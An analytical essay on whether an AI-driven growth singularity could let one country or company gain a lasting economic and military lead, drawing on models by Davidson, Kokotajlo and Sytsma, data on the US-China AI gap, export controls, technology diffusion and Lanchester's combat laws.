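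Even if countries divided the solar system's energy in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country temporarily produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. When it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others will catch up and its share of output will fall. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime, it will still have that 90% after everyone's technology is equally good. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 250, the leader would have had a few years to do this.

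*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Russia as a historical precedent. Partly because of its better military technology, Russia increased its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it remains powerful largely thanks to that land, despite later upheavals. This supports the idea that a country can keep territory after losing the technological lead that won it. The example is weaker evidence about peaceful expansion, because people already lived on the land Russia took, whereas a country that built solar farms around the sun would not have to displace anyone.

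The law on claiming territory and resources in space is incomplete. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars governments from claiming celestial bodies but does not address private ownership, according to a book review in California Globe. Global Security Review reports that the United States and Luxembourg treat resources extracted in space as property that companies can own and sell, while Russia cites the treaty's description of space as the "province of all mankind". MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a clear international ban on exclusive claims would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

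A country might not need resources from space to become dominant. In a comment on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guessed that Earth has enough room for growth to give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, though he said he might be wrong. Binder's figures for solar power on land are consistent with this. If a country that began with a quarter of world output multiplied its output 330-fold before the others had grown at all, it would produce about 99% of the total. Keeping that share would be difficult once the others started to catch up, and resources in space would matter then.

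### Could a small country do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, thinks Davidson's requirements are too strict. In an online exchange with Davidson, he said the United States could obviously outgrow the rest of the world if it led, and argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do so with a six-month lead. He assumed that AI would progress as fast as in his scenario and that nobody would attack or embargo the country.

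In Kokotajlo's account, the small country would become dominant through trade. It would sell software, medicines, films and advice that no one else could match, and spend the income on minerals, factories and labour to build robots that could build more robots. By the time another country had AI of similar quality, the leader would have more than half of the productive capacity that mattered for further growth, and could stop trading. The money it had paid to foreigners would then be nearly worthless, because it would refuse to sell them its best technology. Kokotajlo conceded that an Israel with only 5% of the world's AI computing power would probably not keep its lead for long, since the United States would have more than ten times as much, so he assumed a six-month lead for the sake of argument.

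Davidson's answer was that the leader would not capture so much of the gain:

- Rapid improvement in AI software must slow down eventually. Other countries would then get AI that was about as good, and if industrial expansion still had many years to run, they would have time to catch up.
- The leader would need the knowledge and machines of established companies. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second country to develop the AI.
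- Much of the new production would take place abroad, where other governments could tax it.
- Unless the leading AI company merged with its government, it would do most of its business with foreign firms. Israel would then outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself.

Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligent AI could get around an uncooperative supplier such as ASML. It might buy ASML, steal its data, bribe its employees, or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson doubted that hacking would succeed, because companies like ASML keep their secrets on isolated machines and in people's heads. He also thought rebuilding their equipment through their suppliers would take many months. But he agreed that the leader would have a massive advantage if it could sabotage its rivals and remain the only one with superintelligence for years.

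Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast factories and robots can multiply. A country with 1% of world output would have to grow about a hundredfold to equal everyone else combined, even if no other economy grew. To do that in six months, it would have to double its output about every 27 days. Binder's estimates of the doubling time with known production methods range from four months to a year, so Kokotajlo's claim requires new technology. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanomachines in under three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

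In the Forethought essay, Davidson had made a similar calculation for a single company. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it, and then had nine months before losing its monopoly on advanced AI, could overtake the rest of the world if its capital doubled every month. He first thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later decided that the nine months should start when software progress had plateaued, by which time the company would have better AI and more experience with robots. That made the scenario more plausible to him, but in the exchange with Kokotajlo he still said he would bet against it.

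Both men set aside the possibility of attack in these estimates. A small country would be especially vulnerable because it would have to import most of its materials while visibly on the way to overtaking everyone else.

### Telling a lasting lead from a temporary one

Most technological leads have not lasted. Sytsma gives Britain's early monopoly on machinery and American dominance in semiconductors as examples. In his RAND report, he tries to specify what would have to be different for a lead in AI to keep growing.

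He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is an early lead that lasts for a limited time, from a decisive economic advantage. An advantage is decisive when the lead reinforces itself so strongly that, barring a large outside shock, the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The test is whether the gap tends to grow or shrink. Its present size does not settle this, since a country can have a decisive advantage with only a slight lead, or be losing ground while still far ahead.

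The simplest version of Sytsma's model follows two gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses it. Both are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means equality. In simplified notation, they change as follows:

Rate of change of x = b × z − a × x

Rate of change of z = c × x − d × z

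Here a measures how quickly the follower closes the gap by imitating the leader, and d measures how quickly it catches up in using AI. The leader's learning from wider use of AI is measured by b, and c measures how strongly having better AI encourages wider use. If a and d are positive, the gaps eventually shrink when a × d is greater than b × c, and grow when it is smaller.

For example, let a and d both be 0.2, so a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If b and c are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09, and the gaps from the same initial lead eventually grow by about 10% a year.

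Sytsma calls this loop between use and improvement the development flywheel. He identifies two other ways a lead can reinforce itself. In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI. This makes the parameter *a* negative, so the technology gap widens by itself. In the hardware moat, a richer country spends more on computing infrastructure, uses more AI as a result, and becomes richer still. This can happen even if the follower can copy the AI fairly easily, because the follower cannot afford as many computers to run it.

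Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead tended to disappear. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. At that point, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output each year. In the remaining runs, the lead tended to grow slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

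A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With rapid investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one. In both cases, the lead tended to disappear in about a fifth of runs, because whether a lead lasts in this model depends on the strength of the feedback.

About 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from runs in which better AI sped up its own development. Of the rest, 80 came from the hardware moat and two from the development flywheel. Sytsma reports in a summary of the work that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

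These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities that one country will pull ahead. He drew *a* from between −0.5 and 0.3, which made it negative in five-eighths of all draws. Any negative value makes the lead grow, so most runs were bound to diverge. He derived the lower end from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research and rough assumptions about how much of that gain a follower would fail to copy. A reader who doubts those assumptions should expect fewer lasting leads than he found.

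The model also has only two blocs and leaves out trade between them, so it can't test Davidson's argument that the rest of the world might combine against the leader. It assumes that catching up gets no easier, relative to the size of the gap, as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did get easier, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit could level off at a very large size.

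## How close together the accelerations must be, and how technology spreads

The same lead in time gives a much larger advantage when economies double faster, so there is no fixed number of months within which two growth singularities count as simultaneous. How close together they must be depends on how short the doubling time becomes and on whether the follower can catch up by copying.

### What a six-month lead is worth

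If two countries follow the same growth path six months apart, the follower's output today equals the leader's output six months ago. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown in the past six months, whatever the shape of the growth path.

A ninefold lead, for example, would give the leader 90% of the two countries' combined output, although the lead needed for conquest depends on weapons, allies and geography. Growing ninefold takes about 3.17 doublings, so an economy growing exponentially at a steady rate would have to double every 58 days to do it in six months.

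On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time has to fall much further before a six-month lead produces a ninefold gap in output, because the earlier doublings in those six months were slower. By the formula 1 + L/s, the ratio is 9 when the time left before the leader's singularity is an eighth of its lead, or about 23 days. Output doubles each time half of the remaining time passes, so the next doubling would take about 11 days.

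| Lead in time | Doubling time that gives a ninefold lead, steady exponential growth | Doubling time when the lead becomes ninefold, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 days | 2 days |
| 3 months | 29 days | 6 days |
| 6 months | 58 days | 11 days |
| 1 year | 115 days | 23 days |
| 5 years | 19 months | Nearly 4 months |

Binder estimated that a fully automated economy using known production methods would double every four months to a year. At a steady pace in that range, a six-month head start would make the leader's economy 1.4 to 2.8 times the size of the follower's. That is a substantial advantage, but wars between countries that unequal have often been long and uncertain. To have an economy nine times as large, the leader would have to start one to three years earlier. If new technology cut the doubling time to a month, a head start of about three months would be enough.

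The advantage from a lead also depends on how long the fast growth lasts, not only on its peak rate. If an economy doubled every month for two months and then returned to its old pace, a six-month lead would never put it ahead by more than about a factor of four.

### How long the advantage would last

If both countries meet the same growth ceiling, the follower reaches it six months after the leader, and their outputs are then equal. On a hyperbolic curve, the leader gains a ninefold advantage 23 days before its output would become infinite. It must hit the ceiling within those 23 days, and the follower catches up six months later, so the ninefold advantage lasts less than seven months, however high the ceiling is. If the ceiling ends the acceleration while the leader's doubling time is still longer than 11 days, the advantage never becomes ninefold.

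Steady exponential growth can keep the ratio high for longer, but the ratio starts to fall once the leader reaches the ceiling. Suppose that two equal economies each double every month once they take off, that one takes off six months before the other, and that neither can grow more than 330-fold, roughly the limit that solar power on land would set. The leader passes a ninefold advantage after about three months and reaches the ceiling after a little over eight. The follower gets back to a ninth of the leader's output after a little over eleven months, so the window of ninefold advantage lasts about eight months.

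A government that did nothing with its advantage would lose it within a year. To keep it, the government would have to conquer its rivals, claim resources they could not get later, or hold back their growth while it was still ahead. The follower would mainly have to hold out until the leader's advantage was gone.

### Why equal starting dates are not enough

Two countries could begin to accelerate on the same day and still end up far apart, because on a hyperbolic curve the smaller economy falls further and further behind. In Davidson's equation with k at 0.04, an economy with a starting output of 1 would become infinite after 25 years. An economy a quarter of that size would take 100 years, which gives the larger one a 75-year lead.

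Computing power matters more than total output in the early stages, because it determines how many AI researchers and workers a country can run. *The AI Balance of Power*, an article by Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models, so with identical software the United States could have run about five times as many copies of a model as China. If China's computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, as the computing power used in notable training runs has, China would take about 13 months to reach the United States' starting level.

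China's advantages are in energy and manufacturing. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can build factories much faster than Western countries can. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and shorter construction delays let one double its output every 12 months while the other needs 20, as in Binder's model. If the slower builder took off six months earlier, the faster builder would catch up about 15 months after the slower one took off.

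Countries may also face different limits on output. Limits set by the laws of physics or the best possible technology are the same for everyone, but limits set by land or minerals depend on territory. Britain has about a fortieth of America's land area. If energy from solar panels on land limited output, Britain could match American technology and still reach only about a fortieth of American output, unless it found energy elsewhere.

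The dates on which countries start to accelerate are therefore a poor test of whether their singularities are simultaneous. A better test is whether both countries can reach the same output and, if so, how far apart in time they do.

### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

The calculations so far assume that the leader stays ahead by a fixed amount of time. Daniel Kokotajlo has changed his mind about whether a leader could maintain such a lead.

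In 2019, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if progress was gradual. He assumed that the coming acceleration would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, a slogan he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace he assumed, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months.

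Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that a project could pull ahead of everyone without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and can use every published idea plus its own hoard. If there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leading project has hoarded 100 and its nearest rival 50, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,050. The leader therefore discovers new ideas slightly faster, and the difference between their hoards grows, even though both projects contribute only a small part of the world's research.

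The model depends on AI projects keeping their discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected them to manage this for a few years because leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. He also thought that investors or governments would keep funding the leading project, so it would not have to sell its discoveries. He put the chance that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, assuming progress did follow the accelerated pattern.

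In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo retracted a central part of his argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has hoarded 90 more ideas than its rival, and the rival discovers 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months to find 90, so the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas to stay three years ahead.

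Kokotajlo explained the mistake with two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, while the time between them shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

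If economies double every thirty years, a country with a three-year lead is a tenth of a doubling ahead and has about 7% more output. If shared progress makes everything ten times faster, the doubling time falls to three years and the lead to 0.3 years. The lead is still a tenth of a doubling, so the leader's advantage in output stays at about 7%. That advantage grows only if the lead in time shrinks by a smaller factor than the doubling time, which requires the leader to produce much of its own progress or stop others from sharing it.

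The retraction therefore weakens the case for a single company more than the case for a country. Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably get far enough ahead if it had 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years. A country containing several leading companies could have a larger share. Christiano also accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could.

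A reader of the retraction asked whether the ability to conquer might depend on the number of hoarded ideas after all. Kokotajlo replied that a better model might work that way. A single idea, such as a reliable defence against missiles, could be decisive. But the leader would still need time to turn the idea into equipment. If production took nine months and a rival would have the same idea in four, the secret would give the leader little advantage.

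### How quickly technology has spread in the past

Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by law. From 1718 it punished people who recruited its skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from the 1770s it banned exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, nevertheless sailed for America in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely in 1824 and dropped the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. In 2019 Kokotajlo cited the failure of these laws and argued that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project does.

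The technology spread despite the laws, but slowly. Slater's mill opened about twenty years after Richard Arkwright's first water-powered cotton mill. That delay added little to British power, because the British economy grew by well under half in the same period. An economy that doubled every year would grow a millionfold in twenty years.

Studies of many technologies also show long delays. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, covering 25 technologies, found that poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones. But a country can have a technology such as mobile phones long before most of its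 people own one, and countries have diverged in how intensively they use the technologies they adopt.

Low wages are one reason some countries adopt automation slowly. A machine that costs $30,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $50,000, but not one who earns $5,000. If that cost halved every three years, employers in a low-wage country would have reason to adopt the machine about ten years later than employers in a high-wage one. A poor country could therefore know exactly how to automate its economy and still have little reason to do so for years. This matters less for China and the United States, which both already use robots on a large scale, than for the many countries that might fall behind them.

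Catch-up growth is the best evidence that a determined follower can close a large gap. Davidson points out that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century because they could adopt technologies already developed elsewhere. By the Maddison Project's estimates, Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of America's in 1950 to about four-fifths in 1990. That took forty years, even with access to American markets and the ability to license American technology. A country trying to outgrow the world would presumably deny its rivals both.

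Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that military technology may be harder to copy than consumer goods. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years. A century later, China was still struggling to match the American F-22 fighter more than a decade after it entered service, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that its makers run into a great many small problems. The solutions are more in the experience of engineers and the routines of companies than in blueprints, so stolen plans provide only part of what is needed to build the plane.

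If technology kept spreading at these speeds during a growth singularity, it would hardly help the follower. Even the four years the Soviet Union needed for the bomb are many times longer than the window a six-month lead creates. AI software has spread much faster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used training methods like those of OpenAI's o1. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind the first proprietary model to reach its score. The comparison with fighters suggests that a leader might struggle to keep its AI methods secret but have much less trouble protecting its lead in the physical technologies that the AI helps it develop.

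### Whether copying would speed up too

In his later exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo returned to the speed of leaks and spying. He argued that if one country's technology advanced 100 times faster than today, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, so the product would be obsolete by the time they finished.

Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI as well. Copying ought to be easier than inventing, since the copier starts with clues such as a physical product or a public demonstration. He therefore saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation. A faster economy would also ship and sell its products faster, so foreigners would get them sooner.

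Suppose copying a machine takes human engineers a year. If the leader is advancing 100 times faster than today, it makes a century of ordinary progress in that year. If the follower's AI makes copying ten times faster, the delay falls to about five weeks, in which the leader makes ten years of ordinary progress. If copying also becomes 100 times faster, the delay is less than four days, and the follower is no further behind than it would be today.

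The two men were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind a country without superintelligent AI, or with AI that was six months out of date. He estimated that in the very fast scenario of *AI 2027*, AI would speed up research roughly 100 times more than the AI of six months earlier did. Davidson agreed that in that case a German company relying on Chinese AI six months behind the best might be too slow to catch up. But he thought the company might be able to buy the best American AI and use it to copy American products.

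Whether American AI companies would let foreign customers use their AI to copy American products depends on how many such companies there are and who owns the inventions. A single company that made all the discoveries and sold the resulting products would have good reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy them. If several companies competed, or if the AI company sold its services to manufacturers and didn't own their inventions, a company that refused a German customer would only lose money. The American government would then have to step in to protect American technology.

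Spying would probably become harder in the leading country. Once AI systems did the research, foreign agents would find few or no people who knew the secrets and could be recruited. A country with more advanced AI could also defend its computers better. Davidson accepted this but thought that spying and hacking account for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling products and publishing results matter more.

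The Forethought essay gives a broader reason to expect AI to spread knowledge abroad. If the United States developed AGI first, it would have many AI workers, but most of the world's factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers would be in other countries. AI is most valuable when combined with these, so American companies would compete to offer it to foreign manufacturers. In Davidson's example, American AI would instruct German workers on how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. If this happened everywhere, most of the new industry would develop outside the United States.

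It is less clear that the knowledge would stay in Germany. Davidson wonders whether American companies could tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy the technology, or use their profits to buy most of the world's factories. The workers might also learn little from following instructions for machines they did not understand. Even so, the German government could seize or study robots on its own territory much more easily than robots in Ohio.

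### What it would take to stop technology from spreading

A country that wanted to stop its technology from spreading would have to close several channels at once. Published results can reveal a lot. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on a question, and he thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model lets others train their own models on its answers. Robots, phones and chips are even harder to protect, because a rival needs to take apart only a few copies.

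The government would therefore have to forbid many profitable sales. If the United States banned exports of AI services while China was only slightly behind, Chinese companies could take over the foreign customers. A ban works best when the leader is so far ahead that nobody else can offer a real substitute, so it is better at preserving a large lead than at creating one.

Partial measures are easier. A government can restrict the few inputs that are hardest to replace, as the United States does with advanced chips, and leave other trade alone. Ideas would still spread, but the follower could do less with them. The restrictions would have to last only until the follower had built its own chip industry. In a growth singularity, even a delay of a year or two could be decisive.

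### The current gap between American and Chinese AI

The United States and China are the countries most likely to go through an AI-driven growth singularity first, so the gap between their best AI models gives some idea of how far apart their singularities might start. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison roughly indicates the national gap. It would overstate the gap if China had better closed models.

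The latest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, so Chinese companies led their American competitors in open-weight models.

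Results vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Another 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If so, the private tests would be the better guide, and the gap would be two to three times the estimate from Raschka's index.

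On another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the gap nearly closed for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot first offered it online in October 2026. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that three leading American models scored 53 and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

Cybersecurity tests are more relevant to military power than most of these other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from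 March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

Taken at face value, these gaps are too small to produce an overwhelming lead at the growth rates that known production methods allow. With steady exponential growth, a 93-day lead gives the leader nine times the follower's output only if the economy doubles every 29 days, and a ten-month lead does so only if it doubles about every three months. But a country's output depends on much more than its best model. America's advantage in computing power could make its real lead longer than the one measured by test scores, and China's manufacturing could make it shorter.

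### Export controls and model copying

China has stayed this close despite years of American restrictions on selling it advanced chips, partly because Chinese companies got around them. In a newsletter essay, the commentator Parekh (2026) lists three sources of American help: chips smuggled into China, chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres abroad, and the answers of American models, which they used to train their own. This last technique, called distillation, lets a developer learn from a better model without knowing how it works.

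In November 2026, the American government closed a loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips over the internet even though the physical sale of those chips to China was restricted, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of having sold Chinese companies this kind of access. American AI companies are also trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic described its defences in October and OpenAI described its own in November, according to the notes to *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026).

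It is too early to measure the effect of these steps. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before the new rule, so the model's score reflects the earlier, looser restrictions. Parekh suggests that the American lead, now three to six months, could grow to nine. The rule may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers both a deal-making approach to China and strict enforcement, and expects something in between.

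Kokotajlo's correction explains why these restrictions could matter more later. As long as Chinese companies can learn from American models and rent American chips, American progress speeds up Chinese progress too, and the lead in time tends to shrink as AI advances faster. If the restrictions worked, American progress would do less to speed up Chinese progress. A lead of three or six months might then stay that long while the doubling time fell, so the lead in output would grow.

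These measurements leave out unreleased models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even the date of a public release can be ambiguous. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, based on Moonshot publishing the weights on November 4, but the company had offered the model online since October 23, which would make the gap 52 days. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it could be much longer than those 12 days. If American companies kept their best models private for three months longer than Chinese companies did, the true gap would be about six months instead of three.

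Secrecy would probably increase during a growth singularity. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in the acceleration, using their best systems internally and publishing little. Rivals would then find it hardest to tell how far behind they were when a few months mattered most.

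## How a larger economy becomes military superiority

A larger economy can pay for more weapons and for the research and factories that produce better ones, but developing and building weapons takes time. In the examples above, a six-month head start gave the leader a ninefold advantage in output for only seven or eight months, so its rival might catch up economically before the leader's new weapons were ready.

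### More weapons

A country builds up its arsenal over many years, so the arsenal responds slowly to a rise in output. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of output a year, spend 3 of them on weapons, and own weapons worth 30. One economy then starts doubling every year while the other stays the same size. After three years, the leader's output is eight times the follower's. But if both still spend 3% of output on weapons, the leader's arsenal is worth about 60 and the follower's 39.

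If the leader had spent 30% on weapons from the start, its arsenal would be worth about 333, or 8.5 times the follower's. Even this is too optimistic, because money spent on weapons isn't invested in factories, so it would slow growth just as consumption does in Binder's model. A leader that expects to keep growing would end up with a much larger arsenal if it armed late, but it would be vulnerable until then.

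Switching factories to weapons also takes time. Before the Second World War, the United States had by far the largest economy of the great powers, yet in 1940 it produced only a quarter of the value of munitions that Germany did. By 1943 its production had grown about 25-fold and was nearly three times Germany's. General-purpose robots might switch from making cars to making weapons faster than American workers did, though they would still need explosives plants and other special equipment.

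### Better weapons

New kinds of weapons usually take longer. The US Air Force set out requirements for what became the F-22 fighter in 1981, and the plane entered service in 2005. AI could shorten the design work, but someone still has to build prototypes, fly them and fix what goes wrong.

The armed forces then have to learn to use the new equipment, which may require a new doctrine, or way of organising and fighting. In May 1940, France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, and their tanks were broadly as good. But Germany concentrated its tanks in fast divisions that coordinated by radio, and France fell in six weeks.

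*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the national security experts interviewed for it often considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The paper also gives an example of how far military planning could fall behind. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, a century's worth of progress would take place by 2040, before the first deployment of the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build.

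A delay that affects both countries equally postpones the leader's advantage without reducing it. If each country needs two years to turn a discovery into equipment, the leader's equipment will still be six months ahead of the follower's, but everyone will have had two years' warning. Time spent moving forces and fighting hurts the leader more, because the follower can keep catching up in the meantime. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 took more than five months to assemble its forces in the Gulf. A similar delay would use up most of an eight-month window.

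Some weapons avoid most of these delays. A cyberweapon needs no factory or shipping, so it might be one of the first military products of a lead in AI. Ukrainian drone makers have changed their designs within weeks in response to Russian jamming. A short lead in AI would therefore matter most in fighting that depends on software and simple hardware.

### Numbers against quality

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple way to compare the value of more weapons with the value of better ones. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each force destroys enemy units. Then:

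Rate of change of A = −b × B

Rate of change of B = −a × A

As the battle goes on, a × A² and b × B² both shrink at the rate 2 × a × b × A × B, so the difference between them stays constant. This is Lanchester's square law. If a force of 3 fights a force of 1 and their units are equally good, the difference is 3² − 1², or 8. When the smaller force is gone, the larger one has √8 units left, or about 2.8, so it has lost less than 6% of its strength.

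The smaller force could fight the larger one to a draw only if each of its units were nine times as effective. By the same formula, a force with a ninefold advantage in numbers would win with losses of only 0.6%. The law also shows why a coalition has to fight together. A force of 2 would lose to a combined force of 3, but it could defeat three separate forces of 1 in turn and have a force of 1 left.

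The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and that the losing side fights until it is destroyed. In a narrow pass or a city street, much of the larger force may be unable to fire. If the battle is a series of one-on-one fights, Lanchester's linear law applies, and a force of 3 beats a force of 1 and has 2 left.

Real battles fit neither law well. In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine statistical tests and says that none established the square law. Seven of the nine used data from just two battles, Kursk and the Ardennes, so they are less independent than he suggests. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic version all fitted the daily data from these battles about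 equally poorly. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports that successive historical studies found no clear relationship between the numbers on each side and their losses.

Predictions may be more accurate for periods of continuous fighting. In an early study of Iwo Jima, they matched American casualties reasonably well, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018). In a study of Korean War battles, analysts made simulated units follow the real units' tactics and predicted casualties to within 1 to 13%.

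The choice of law matters most when the lead is small. A force nine times as large as its enemy, with equally good units, should win under any of the laws. With a lead of two or three to one, terrain, surprise and tactics could easily decide the outcome.

### How well output predicts victory

The Second World War is the best-documented test of economic strength in a long war between industrial powers. According to *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998), the Allied great powers had 2.4 times the prewar output of the Axis great powers. This counts the United States and the Soviet Union, which entered the war later. The ratio fell to 2 to 1 in 1941 and rose to 3.3 to 1 in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944, the Allies made two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and five times as many tanks.

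Germany and Japan came close to succeeding before the Allies won. Harrison attributes the early Axis victories to surprise, speed and skill in concentrating forces. Economic size became decisive from 1942, when the conflict became a war of attrition and the Allies could replace their losses more easily. A threefold lead in output was therefore enough to win eventually, but the war was still long and destructive.

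Conquest also brought the Axis less than its leaders expected. By 1942 Germany and Japan had taken over territories with a prewar population of nearly 350 million. If those territories had kept producing as they did in 1938, the Axis would have roughly matched the output of the Allies, excluding China. But incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, and what remained was hard to extract. A leading nation could have the same problem if it depended on captured factories, but with enough robots of its own it might not need them.

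Total output can be a misleading measure of power when one country is much poorer than the other. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that a country's power depends on the resources it has left after feeding, governing and protecting its own people. As a rough measure, he multiplies total output by output per person. If two countries have the same total output but one has ten times as many people, its score is a tenth of the other's. Beckley found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than total output did.

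Harrison's figures allow a quick check of Beckley's measure against two campaigns. Before the war, China had about 1.4 times the output of Japan and its colonies but less than half their income per person, so the measure puts Japan ahead. Japan did win most of the early battles, and the Chinese economy disintegrated. The Soviet Union had about the same output as Germany and 40% of its income per person, so the measure puts Germany ahead by two and a half times. But the Soviet Union survived the invasion and helped defeat Germany. It had powerful allies, which complicates the comparison, but Harrison also considers its survival an exception to the usual fate of poor countries under massive attack.

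If a country's output rose tenfold while its population stayed the same, its score on Beckley's measure would rise a hundredfold. No past war between major powers involved gaps of that size, so there is little evidence that the measure would still work.

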